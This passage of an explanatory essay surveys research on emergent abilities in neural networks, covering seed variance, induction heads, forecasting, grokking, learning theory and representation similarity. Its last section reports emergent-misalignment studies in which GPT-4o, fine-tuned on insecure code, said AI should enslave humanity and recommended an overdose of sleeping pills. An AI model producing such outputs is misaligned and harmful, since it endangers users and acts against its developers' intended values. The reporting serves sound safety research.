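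Training large language models hundreds of times would cost too much. Zhao and colleagues therefore took finished Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights, and continued training with 80 seeds. With 10 per cent of MMLU examples in the training text, the runs of the half-billion-parameter model fell into two groups. One group never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format and scored near zero, while the other scored at least the 25 per cent expected from guessing. All runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format. Since most of the weights in each run came from the same finished model, this is only indirect evidence about how much full training runs would differ.

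Given these results, a developer can at best estimate the chance that a training run will produce an ability of this kind and how well a successful run will perform. Both changed gradually with model size in the addition experiments. But a company that trains only one very large model could not predict whether that run would succeed, even with excellent estimates, unless the chance was close to 0 or 1.

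### What changes inside a model when an ability appears

Seeds also affect *when* an ability appears. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia, a series of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. In one task, the model saw a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, and had to supply the missing number. They dated the ability to the first saved copy in which the correct token was the model's most likely output.

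Models of the same size trained on the same data acquired the ability at very different points in training, and some of the smaller models never acquired it. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did, and larger models acquired it earlier on average. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so strict scoring cannot explain the jump. However, saved copies are usually 1,000 training steps apart, so a change over several hundred steps would look instantaneous.

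To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first copy that had the ability with the copy just before it. They ran both on the same text, then ran the earlier copy again with the attention shares in one head replaced by those from the later copy. They left the weights unchanged. They repeated this for every head and picked the 16 whose replacement raised the probability of the correct answer the most. They excluded heads whose attention had merely moved towards the first token, which is common and has little to do with the task. Replacing the shares in all 16 heads together recovered most of the improvement. No single head was enough, because several had learned complementary patterns.

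They found similar results for three other tasks: continuing a numbered list, working out which of two people in a sentence receives something, and completing a word that had occurred before. The last task depends on a mechanism known as an *induction head*. Suppose a text contains the token "atten" followed by "tion", and "atten" later occurs again. In an early layer, a *previous-token head* adds to the vector at "tion" the information that "atten" came before it. At the second "atten", an induction head in a later layer uses this information to locate "tion" and copies it as the prediction. The later step needs the result of the earlier one, so a single-layer network cannot do this.

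The replacement experiment supports the claim that attention was the bottleneck, since the earlier copy could use the right attention shares before it could produce them. But these shares contain much of the answer. In the number task, once a head attends to the missing number, the rest of the model only has to copy it. Better attention might help much less with an ability that involves more than finding the right token.

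Experiments by Baherwani and colleagues on artificial data help to explain why attention patterns appear suddenly. In one task, each output was the XOR of three particular cells out of 16, so it was 1 if an odd number of those three were 1. The network had to find the right three among 560 possible sets, and finding two of them didn't help, because the XOR of two random cells gives no information about the XOR of all three. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped sharply each time the network found the cells for another output. When the researchers nudged the attention towards the correct cells, the network learned smoothly and almost immediately.

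Longer inputs made the search harder. In a task based on cellular automata, networks made no progress within 10,000 steps when each row had 512 cells, although the rule for computing each cell was no more complicated than for short rows. With the same kind of nudge, progress began after about 100 steps regardless of row length. Networks with more attention heads learned faster. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head searches separately, so having more heads improves the chance of finding the pattern. This would explain why larger models acquire abilities earlier on average, while the timing for any one model still depends on chance.

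Krakauer and colleagues would accept a jump as emergence only with evidence of internal reorganisation, and the attention patterns are roughly that kind of evidence. This evidence covers only elementary abilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters. Baherwani and colleagues also based each result on a single text, because the ability often appeared at different times for different texts. A model that can copy one string may therefore fail on another, and a score averaged over many texts would rise more gradually than the score on any one text.

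### A forecast issued during training

If an ability depends on an earlier mechanism, researchers could watch for the mechanism and predict the ability before it appears. Howe (2026) tested this for induction heads in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, using the previous-token head as the warning sign. Tatsuya Aoyama and Ethan Wilcox had already used the training settings and the statistics of the text to predict when induction heads form, but their method gave the same prediction for every seed. Howe wanted a separate forecast for each training run.

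The main experiment used 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. They learned an artificial language in which the current token determines how likely each next token is and passages often repeat. The ability counted as present once repetition lowered the loss by at least 2, which makes the correct token about seven times as probable. It appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The warning sign was that an attention head in the first layer attended to previous tokens strongly enough to pass a fixed threshold. It came a median of 975 steps before the ability, or about 15 per cent of the run. The rank correlation between the two times was 0.977, where 1 would mean that the networks acquired the ability in exactly the same order as they showed the warning sign.

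A simple rule based on the training loss had the same rank correlation, but its median warning was only 50 steps, so it detected the ability at about the time the ability appeared. A high correlation alone therefore doesn't make a forecast useful, and Howe argues that researchers should always report the warning time with it.

To check for false alarms, Howe trained 15 more networks that could not acquire the ability, ten because their language contained no repetition and five because they had only one layer. The alarm did not go off in any of them. Howe then used 15 of the earlier 30 networks to turn the alarm into a prediction, a range 300 steps wide for when the ability would appear in each run. The ability appeared within the predicted range in all 15 of the others.

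For the blind tests, Howe fixed and published the rule before training any new networks. In the first test, the networks were wider and the language contained less repetition, and the predicted range was right for all ten networks. The second test used a different artificial language, and the range was right for nine networks out of ten, as expected from ranges designed to be right 90 per cent of the time. Neither test produced any false alarms.

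Howe then designed a language to make the rule fail. In this *trap language*, the previous token helps to predict the next one even when nothing repeats, so previous-token heads are useful for reasons unrelated to induction. The rule gave a false alarm in all ten networks that could not acquire induction. A combined rule, which also required the first slight signs of the ability in the network's outputs, gave none. In ten networks that could acquire induction, the combined rule perfectly predicted the order in which they did so, with a median warning of 1,900 steps. Previous-token heads had been a reliable warning sign in the first language only because they had no other use there. Anyone monitoring a model trained on ordinary text should expect the same problem as in the trap language, because previous tokens are useful there for countless reasons.

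The fixed interval of 975 steps did not hold up either. Halving the learning rate, or the number of examples per step, made the gap more than twice as long. Across 80 networks with various settings, the alarm instead came after about 84 per cent of the time the ability took to appear:

$$t_{\text{ability}} \approx 1.19 \times t_{\text{alarm}}$$

In a third blind test, at a new learning rate, the ability appeared at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time in all five networks. This rule is more general but much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,400, it predicts that the ability will appear between steps 5,994 and 7,344, a range of 1,350 steps. In the original 30 networks, the ability appeared within a span of only 1,750 steps, so a researcher could predict it almost as well from a few earlier runs.

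There were also few tests. Howe's combined rule gave no false alarms in 33 networks that could not acquire the ability, but a rule that gives false alarms for 8 per cent of such networks would still have about a 6 per cent chance of giving none in 33. Howe worked alone and published the predictions in a personal repository rather than with an independent registry. Howe does report many of the paper's failed predictions, including several from earlier work on grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after it has fitted its training data.

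In seven public models, five Pythia and two OLMo, the previous-token head formed before the induction ability did, which provides some independent support for the order of events. Howe found that all five Pythia models acquired induction at the same point in training, while Baherwani and colleagues found that the timing varied by seed. These findings are compatible because induction appears early and the saved copies are too far apart in training to reveal small differences. One of the Pythia models later lost much of its induction ability, so a forecast that an ability will appear does not guarantee that the finished model will have it.

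Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that an outcome that is unpredictable at the start of training can become predictable later. The seed influences when the previous-token head forms but has much less effect on what happens after that. So far, this applies only to small models, and to abilities that someone has already named and whose precursors are known. Nobody knows a comparable precursor for most of the abilities that worry people, such as finding flaws in software. Howe adds that a company training a single very large model has no runs from other seeds for calibrating a forecast, and no versions lacking the ability for measuring false alarms. The company could train small models without the relevant data to measure false alarms, but it would then have to assume that the warning sign works the same way in the large model.

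### Forecasts for the largest models

For the largest models, the available forecasts mostly concern overall performance. Individual tests are a poor basis for long-term trends because models soon reach the maximum score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a statistical method for comparing models that never took the same tests, by placing model capabilities and test difficulties on one scale. The research group Epoch AI uses this method in its Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, it reported that the highest score on the index had risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Other models had improved by 6 points a year.

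The line of 14 points a year describes results that were already known, so it is not a successful forecast. But the difference between the two rates shows how such a forecast can fail. The first reasoning model on Epoch AI's list, o1-mini, scored about 137 in September 2024. Someone who expected 6 points a year from there would have predicted about 140 for mid-April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 scored 147. The prediction would have been too low because developers had changed how models work, which no one could have learned from a curve fitted to the older models.

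Even an accurate forecast of the index would not show which abilities will improve, because two models with the same score can differ in what they do well. A rise of 14 points could come from better programming, better mathematics or a little of everything. Epoch AI has also made more specific projections. According to its impact report for 2025, it extrapolated trends in computing power and data to 2030 in a study for Google DeepMind, and estimated the effect on performance in software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction. Each of these fields still includes thousands of separate abilities.

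Other researchers have tried to predict single abilities from smaller models, using methods that require a task to test each ability. Charlie Snell and colleagues gave models extra training on a task the models could not yet do, and the ability then appeared at smaller sizes than it otherwise would. A developer could treat its appearance as an early sign that a larger model will acquire the ability without extra training. Shengding Hu and colleagues proposed measuring success rates finely enough to detect progress in models that seem to fail completely, which addresses the problem with small tests that Schaeffer and colleagues identified.

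Ganguli and colleagues point out that a language model accepts any text as input, so developers may not think of a task that would reveal an ability, and the ability stays unknown until someone asks for it. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but the model still had the full range of GPT-3's abilities, and players soon found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic.

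## Cases in which an emergent quality has been derived, and theories with fewer variables

Most of the forecasts above extrapolate from already trained networks. For a few simple networks, researchers have instead calculated from the task what training will produce, or worked out from the finished weights why an ability holds for every input. These networks are too small to be useful, but they are a fair test of the claim that nobody can derive a network's abilities from its units.

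### Learning in stages

A *deep linear network* is a multilayer network without the nonlinear function $f$. It can compute only what a single layer can, but during training its error often stays flat for a long time, drops quickly, and then stays flat again. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derives a formula for these drops.

Suppose a network has to learn the properties of four things. Nine of the properties separate animals from plants, and two separate the canary from the salmon:

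| Properties | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine that separate animals from plants | ½ | ½ | −½ | −½ |
| Two that separate the canary from the salmon | ½ | −½ | 0 | 0 |

Each row corresponds to a *mode*, a pattern across the inputs that goes with a pattern across the outputs. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, finds the modes of any such data. In this example, the strength $s$ of a mode is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The first mode has 36 entries of ½ or −½, whose squares add up to 9, so its strength is 3. The second has four such entries and a strength of 1.

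If the weights start very small and the modes don't interfere with one another, each mode behaves like the network of two weights in the discussion of learning opacity. There the product of the weights had to reach 1, and here the product $a$ has to reach $s$. When the two weights are equal and the steps are small, gradient descent gives

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{2}{T}\,a\,(s - a)$$

where $t$ counts passes through the data and the time constant $T$ is 1 divided by the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because $a$ is small, and it stops when $a$ reaches $s$. The solution, for a starting value of $a_0$, is

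$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/T}}{e^{2st/T} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

Setting $a$ to half of $s$ and solving for $t$ gives the time at which the network has half learned the mode:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{T}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\right)$$

With $a_0 = 0.001$, this is about $1.33T$ for the mode of strength 3 and $3.45T$ for the mode of strength 1. At $2T$, the network has learned 98 per cent of the difference between animals and plants but only 5 per cent of the difference between the canary and the salmon. So at this stage it describes the two animals almost identically, although no example in its training data does so.

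A single layer trained on the same data has no such stage. Each of its modes follows $a(t) = s(1 - e^{-t/T})$, so it has half learned both modes at $t = 0.69T$. The stages come from depth alone, since the two networks can compute the same functions. For this reason, *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), which extends this theory towards ReLU networks, treats deep linear networks as a way to study how depth by itself affects learning. *Neural networks* (2023), a review, adds that deep linear networks reproduce, at least qualitatively, much of how children's concepts develop, including how broad categories split into narrower ones.

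For convenience, Saxe and colleagues assumed that the inputs are uncorrelated and that the starting weights are arranged so that the modes never compete. They tested the formula on 32 items with 1,000 properties each, which they generated from a branching tree of categories. It was still a good approximation when the weights started from small random values, and also when the units had an S-shaped nonlinear function. They warned that the agreement with nonlinear networks probably depends on the problem.

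Within its limits, the formula gives the state at any moment without going through the earlier ones, which is what weak emergence rules out. Its predictions also don't depend much on the seed. Starting from weights whose product is ten times smaller delays the two modes to $1.72T$ and $4.61T$ but leaves their order unchanged. Havlík's premise that nobody can work out from the data what a network will learn is therefore false for this kind of network. But a deep linear network cannot compute even XOR, so the case by itself is little evidence about abilities that require nonlinear units.

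### Addition on a circle

The best-studied nonlinear case is *modular addition*, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used a cycle of 113 numbers, which gives 12,769 possible sums, and trained a one-layer transformer on 30 per cent of them. The transformer soon answered all the training sums correctly but did badly on the rest, as if it had memorised the answers. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose rapidly to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

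Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the finished network adds. Imagine the numbers from 0 to 112 spaced around a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding two angles. The network represents each number $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and the whole number $k$, the frequency, sets how many times the numbers go round the circle. It combines the two inputs using the identities

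$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

For every possible answer $c$, it then calculates

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

which has its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer.

One frequency is not enough in practice, because some wrong answer always scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer, and a little noise would confuse the two. The network mainly used five frequencies, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The wrong answers that score close to 1 differ from one frequency to another, so adding the five scores separates the correct answer from the rest. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than about 2.6.

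The evidence for this account is unusually strong. Sums of these five cosines explain 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely follow a simple formula in a single frequency, and replacing those units with the formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the components of the output scores for the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70 per cent. When they removed the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry these frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that results from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

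With the algorithm known, they could look for it in earlier copies of the network. One of their measures, the *restricted loss*, keeps only the five frequencies in the output and shows how well the network would do with the new algorithm alone. Another, the *excluded loss*, removes those frequencies and shows how well the network does on the training sums without it. The two measures divide the training into three phases:

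| Passes through the data | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorised the training sums and made no use of the five frequencies. |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The circular algorithm gradually formed, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The network lost its memorised answers, and the test loss suddenly fell. |

*Weight decay*, a part of the training procedure that steadily shrinks all the weights, causes the last phase. The circular algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so once it works, memorisation keeps the weights larger without improving the network's answers. Without weight decay or something similar, these networks did not grok. The ability had been building up for about 8,000 passes by the time accuracy jumped, but no test of the network's answers would have revealed this.

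This explained the jump but did not forecast it. Both measures require the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues knew only from the finished network, and they acknowledged they could not predict when the jump would occur.

### Why training finds waves

Later work has explained why a network trained on sums learns sines and cosines. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler network in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. It had 512 hidden units and no attention, and was trained on addition over a cycle of 23 numbers. Every unit settled on a single frequency, and together the units covered all 11 frequencies possible for a cycle of that length.

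The reason why one layer of units can multiply cosines is easiest to see if each unit squares its sum instead of applying a ReLU. A unit whose input weights follow a wave shifted by an angle $\phi$ receives $\cos(wa + \phi) + \cos(wb + \phi)$. Squaring this produces several terms, among them

$$2\cos(wa+\phi)\cos(wb+\phi) = \cos(w(a+b) + 2\phi) + \cos(w(a-b))$$

The first term on the right contains the sum $a + b$, shifted by $2\phi$. He and colleagues found that each unit's output weights follow a wave with exactly this doubled shift, which cancels the shift in the useful term. The shift remains in most of the unwanted terms, and because the units' shifts are spread evenly around the circle, these terms average out to zero. He and colleagues describe the result as a majority vote among noisy units. The vote is imperfect because some unwanted terms survive and give the wrong answers $2a$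 and $2b$ about half as much support as the correct answer, which still gets the most.

They also explained how a unit gets its frequency. At the start, a unit's random weights contain a little of every frequency. The frequency that starts largest, with its input and output shifts closest to the right relation, grows exponentially faster than the others. Someone who knows only the task can therefore predict that each unit will specialise in one frequency, and can often predict which one if they also have the starting weights. Changing the random seed changes which unit gets which frequency but not the kind of solution.

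Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, derived the waves from the task itself. In the first of three stages, the output layer learns to fit the training answers using whatever random features the hidden layer happens to have, which amounts to memorisation. Once the fit is almost perfect, there is hardly any error left to change the hidden layer. Weight decay keeps the fit slightly imperfect, and the small remaining error carries information about the answers back to the hidden units. In the second stage, each unit independently adjusts its weights $\mathbf{w}$ to increase the quantity

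$$\mathcal{E}(\mathbf{w}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|\tilde{Y}^{\top}\sigma(X\mathbf{w})\right\|^2$$

where $X$ contains the inputs, $\sigma$ is the unit's nonlinear function and $\tilde{Y}$ contains the correct answers with their averages subtracted. It measures how strongly the unit's activity is related to the answers. In the third stage the units begin to affect one another, and the error pushes them towards features that are still missing.

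For modular addition with an odd number of values and squaring units, Tian proved that every local maximum of $\mathcal{E}$ is a wave with a single frequency, so a unit that climbs to any maximum ends up with a single frequency. In an experiment with a cycle of 71 numbers, networks with slight weight decay grokked and those without it did not, as the theory implies. Tian also showed that too few training examples can remove these maxima and leave only others that correspond to memorisation.

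Nanda and colleagues had already found the waves, so Tian did not predict an unknown result. But the theorem covers a large family of operations, called groups, and states which features to expect for each. This is close to what it would take to refute Havlík's premise about data, because the waves were not in the labels, although the ability to add was.

### Whether a derivation removes emergence

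Havlík rejects this kind of response in his discussion of grokking. He criticises a 2025 study by Li and colleagues, who reported grokking during the training of a large language model. They found that as the model begins to generalise, the routes that different training examples take through it become more orderly and more alike, and they presented this as a mechanistic explanation. Havlík replies that demystifying emergence is the wrong goal, because emergence was never mystical. In his view, it is the natural process by which parts that lack a property jointly produce it, and examining the parts more closely does not change that.

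He is right about emergence in this sense. No unit in Nanda and colleagues' network can add, and the full explanation of how the network adds does not change that.

But Havlík also holds that a description of each neuron is not enough, even in principle, to deduce how a network generalises. The addition network is a counterexample. Given the formulas for the hidden units and the weights that connect them to the output, anyone who knows school trigonometry can work out that the network adds, and why it also does so for sums that were not in its training data. By Bedau's definition the ability is not weakly emergent, because the derivation does not go through the cases one by one.

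The derivation is not quite a proof, because the cosines explain 95 per cent of the variance on average, and an average does not limit the worst-case error. To be certain of every answer, one would have to calculate a limit on that error or run all 12,769 sums, which takes a computer moments.

### Whether these cases scale

Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to explain one ability of a tiny network, and wrote that larger models would require automated methods and measures not tied to a single task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found exact analysis difficult even for other kinds of modular arithmetic, because not every operation has a known formula like the one for addition. The best sign of progress for addition was that a few frequencies came to dominate, while for multiplication it was that the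 waves became mostly sines or mostly cosines. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) found that grokking becomes weaker as the number of values to add rises from two to five, and reported that it is still hard to explain how large language models do modular addition.

Networks can solve the same task in different ways. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies had found that simple networks without attention use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, that one-layer transformers use far fewer, and that different training settings can lead to different circuits. Researchers who had explained one addition network therefore could not assume that the next one worked the same way.

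Tian could derive the features because a short formula defines the task completely. Nobody has such a formula for English text, so even a perfect theory of training would lack an input it needs to derive a language model's features. This seems a bigger obstacle than the number of weights.

### Learning mechanics

Some researchers think a theory of large networks is possible if it leaves most of the detail out. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, call the theory they expect *learning mechanics*, by analogy with the branches of physics that describe how forces move things. It would describe how training changes a few summary quantities, and they want it to make numerical predictions that experiments can refute. They point to five lines of evidence that it is taking shape:

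- *Solvable cases*. Deep linear networks are the standard example, and Simon and colleagues compare their role to that of the hydrogen atom in physics.
- *Limits*. Calculations often become simpler for infinitely wide networks, much as the gas laws hold exactly only for infinitely many molecules. In one such limit the hidden features hardly change during training, while in another they adapt to the data. Which of the two occurs depends on how far one scales down the network's output.
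- *Simple empirical laws*. Scaling laws for the loss are the best known.
- *Theories of settings*. Theory now tells engineers how to adjust the learning rate as a network gets wider, so they can tune it on a small model and reuse it for a large one.
- *Universal behaviour*. Networks with different designs and data often end up alike in some respects.

One of the laws concerns the curvature of the loss, or how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. Suppose the loss along some direction is a parabola with curvature $h$, and the weights are at a distance $x$ from its lowest point. One step with learning rate $\epsilon$ changes the distance to $(1 - \epsilon h)x$. If $h$ is greater than $2/\epsilon$, each step overshoots the lowest point and lands farther from it than before. In real networks trained on all the data at once, the largest curvature typically rises until it is close to $2/\epsilon$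 and then stays there. Researchers can explain why it stops at that value, but they cannot yet explain why it rises in realistic networks.

*Neural collapse* is a law about what a classifier has learned. Late in training, the vectors in the last hidden layer for all the training pictures of one class gather tightly around their average. The averages of the different classes also arrange themselves as symmetrically as possible, each at the same distance from every other. Three classes form an equilateral triangle and four form a tetrahedron. Seen from the centre, the cosine of the angle between any two of $C$ classes is

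$$-\frac{1}{C-1}$$

so the angle is 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. Vardan Papyan and colleagues reported this pattern in 2020, and others later proved that it minimises the usual classification loss when there is a little weight decay. Someone who knows only the number of classes can therefore predict the geometry of the last hidden layer, although it has thousands of units and nobody designed it. The law is just as notable for what it omits. It puts cats as far from dogs as from lorries, and it does not help to predict how the network will classify a new photograph.

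Simon and colleagues argue that the obstacle to a theory is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". Stein and Raidl also stressed that nothing about training is hidden, but they reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. The disagreement is partly about words. Simon and colleagues use "opacity" to mean hidden information, whereas a process can be opaque in Beisbart's sense because it is complex, even if nothing about it is hidden.

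The more substantial disagreement is about how many questions can be answered with a few quantities. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that networks are fully specified but finds the predictive reach of current theory narrow. Regularities in deep learning usually hold only in settings close to those where researchers found them, whereas the law of gravity that describes falling objects on Earth also explains the Moon's orbit. Simon and colleagues concede much of this. Nobody can yet calculate the exponent of a scaling law from the data and the network's design, and there is no general solvable model in which both the units and the training are nonlinear. They expect major progress on such problems within ten years. So far, their laws mostly predict losses, geometry and good training settings, not the abilities that surprised people in language models.

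### Whether different networks learn the same thing

The fifth line of evidence matters most for explaining one network by studying another. If networks with different seeds and designs learn the same internal representations, a laborious analysis of one network would apply to many. Simon and colleagues cite much evidence for this convergence. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. As language models improve, their representations also become more similar to those in vision models, which led Minyoung Huh and colleagues to suggest that all these models approach a single representation of the world.

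But Simon and colleagues also report a 2026 finding by Gröger and colleagues that this apparent convergence depends crucially on how one measures similarity. A small invented example shows how that can happen. Two networks place six things along a line:

| | Canary | Robin | Oak | Rose | Car | Van |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 30 | 31 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 30 | 31 | 10 | 11 |

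In both networks, the nearest neighbour of the canary is the robin, that of the oak is the rose, and that of the car is the van. The two representations would therefore count as identical under a measure based on nearest neighbours. They would be almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.04) under a measure that compares all fifteen distances, because birds are close to plants in network A and close to vehicles in network B. Whether the networks have learned "the same thing" depends on whether one cares about fine groupings or the overall layout.

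The same problem arises with networks trained on modular addition. Two of them with different seeds may use different frequencies. A unit-by-unit comparison would then find that they disagree, while a description in terms of waves on a circle fits both. Because Fourier waves are specific to modular addition, *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) used the method of Nanda and colleagues to study this question in networks trained on other group operations. A claim that representations are universal is unclear unless one specifies the level of description at which they match.

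### An attempt to measure emergence

If a representation stays the same while the units beneath it vary, one might hope to measure how far it has become independent of them. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, tried this in a small network that predicts the next step of a chaotic sequence. It has 500 units with fixed random connections. Only a layer of ten units after them, the bottleneck, learns by gradient descent, and a simple linear readout makes the prediction. The learned representation $V$ consists of the three directions in which the activity of the bottleneck varies most. Their main measure is

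$$\Psi = I(V; V') - \big[\,I(X_1; V') + I(X_2; V') + \dots + I(X_N; V')\,\big]$$

Here $V'$ is the representation one step later, $X_1$ to $X_N$ are the present activities of the $N$ units, and $I$ is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. $\Psi$ is therefore positive if the present representation provides more information about $V'$ than the sum of what each unit provides separately.

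In the simplest example, two units switch between 0 and 1 at random, except that their XOR never changes. Knowing the XOR now gives its next value, which is 1 bit of information, while knowing either unit alone gives nothing, so $\Psi$ is 1. If three units all copy the same lasting value, each supplies the whole bit, and $\Psi$ is $1 - 3 = -2$, because the formula subtracts the shared bit once for each unit. Rajpal and Goodman correct for information shared by pairs of units, but not by larger groups.

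The network's prediction error fell steadily during training, but $\Psi$ decreased until about the tenth pass through the data and then rose, completing half of its rise by about the fortieth. When Rajpal and Goodman shuffled the sequence that the network had to predict, $\Psi$ still dipped early but did not recover. The rise therefore seems to depend on learning the real structure of the sequence.

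A second measure, $\Lambda$, compares networks whose fixed parts have different settings $\theta$. Leaving out a correction for differences in input and starting weights, it is

$$\Lambda = 1 - \frac{I(\theta; F(V))}{I(\theta; F(X))}$$

where $F(V)$ measures how well the representation tracks the true state of the chaotic system, and $F(X)$ summarises the raw activity of the units. It is 1 if the representation carries no trace of the settings. $\Lambda$ rose from about 0.78 to 0.96 and made half of that rise within eight passes, long before $\Psi$ recovered. The networks thus became alike first and acquired the structure of the task later.

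A positive $\Psi$ is sufficient for emergence by the criterion Rajpal and Goodman use, but $\Psi$ was negative throughout, as they expected with 500 overlapping units. The results therefore do not establish emergence, and they interpret only the changes in $\Psi$. These changes show at most that the representation's future became more predictable from the representation itself, relative to its predictability from the single units.

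The measure may still be useful. *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (Rajpal and Goodman, 2026) reports that networks with more emergent structure by this measure also did better on new chaotic systems. It also reports a similar fall and rise in recordings from the brains of rats learning a maze. Krakauer and colleagues asked for evidence of internal reorganisation in place of test scores, and a measure like $\Psi$ is a reasonable attempt to supply it. Nobody has yet shown that it can reveal anything about a large language model that a good test would miss.

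### Studying the parts or the whole

If researchers need a description with few variables, starting with the units may be the wrong approach. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that researchers should not start there, since scientists usually study complex systems as wholes. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer had made a related argument in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2023), using a thought experiment in which a laboratory releases a "Newformer", a model with a completely new design that beats every transformer. Methods for analysing attention would be useless on it, but tests of what models do with text would work immediately.

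Before transformers, most language models were recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and update an internal state. Researchers had developed ways to visualise how this state changed, but these methods became largely irrelevant when the field switched to transformers. Holtzman and colleagues point out that nobody had fully explained recurrent language models by the time they were replaced.

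They also argue that researchers who look at the parts without knowing what the whole does may misjudge what they find. Several groups discovered that the vectors language models use for words point in a surprisingly narrow range of directions. They took this for a defect and tried to correct it, but later work suggested that it may be harmless or even helpful. By contrast, the researchers who found induction heads started from behaviour. They noticed that transformers copy from earlier text, looked for the attention heads responsible, and then discovered the more general mechanism.

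Researchers in mechanistic interpretability can answer that behaviour alone may not show what matters. Grokking is their best example, because Nanda and colleagues could see the new algorithm forming long before the network's answers changed. They also noted that the loss of large models falls smoothly, but that this does not explain why particular abilities appear. Two models can also give the same answers on every test for different reasons, then differ on an input nobody tried.

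This answer counts against studying only behaviour, but Holtzman and colleagues want a catalogue of behaviours to guide the search for mechanisms. Simon and colleagues likewise expect research at several levels. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality to psychology.

The solved cases don't clearly support either side. Saxe and colleagues' test network had about 33,000 weights, but their theory tracks at most 32 modes. The account of the addition network relies on five frequencies, each spread over dozens of units. Neither explanation is a list of what each unit does, and no one could have found either from the network's answers alone. Researchers had to look inside the network and describe what they saw in terms of something other than units. Mathematicians had invented the right terms for modular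 addition two centuries earlier, but no one knows the corresponding terms for most of what language models do.

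## A test case: broad misbehaviour after narrow training

*Emergent misalignment* is a surprising behaviour in which a language model trained to do one harmful thing starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. (A model is misaligned if it acts against the values its developers meant it to have.) Researchers have proposed the term *persona*, which may help explain this behaviour, as waves helped explain modular addition. Researchers who did not know the result had a chance to predict it, and several groups have since tested explanations of it on new models and data.

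### The insecure-code experiment

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned finished models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, by continuing their training on a small set of new examples. The set had about 6,000 requests for programming help, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the data mentioned the flaws. According to a summary by Nature Asia, the fine-tuned GPT-4o then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time.

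It also changed in ways that had nothing to do with code. It sometimes answered philosophical questions by saying that AI should enslave humanity. When a user wrote "hey I feel bored", it recommended a large dose of sleeping pills without explaining the danger, as Boing Boing (2025) reported. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the measured rate of misalignment depends strongly on the questions. About 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the selected questions.

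In the most informative control, Betley and colleagues kept the code nearly the same but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security course. After fine-tuning on this version, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the flawed code cannot have caused it by itself.

The effect also differs from a jailbreak, which gets a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. As *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out, the fine-tuned model can still refuse direct harmful requests. The effect is not simply a loss of competence either. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) excludes such cases by definition, and counts only misbehaviour in which both the questions and the answers go beyond the subject of the fine-tuning.

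### Whether anyone expected it

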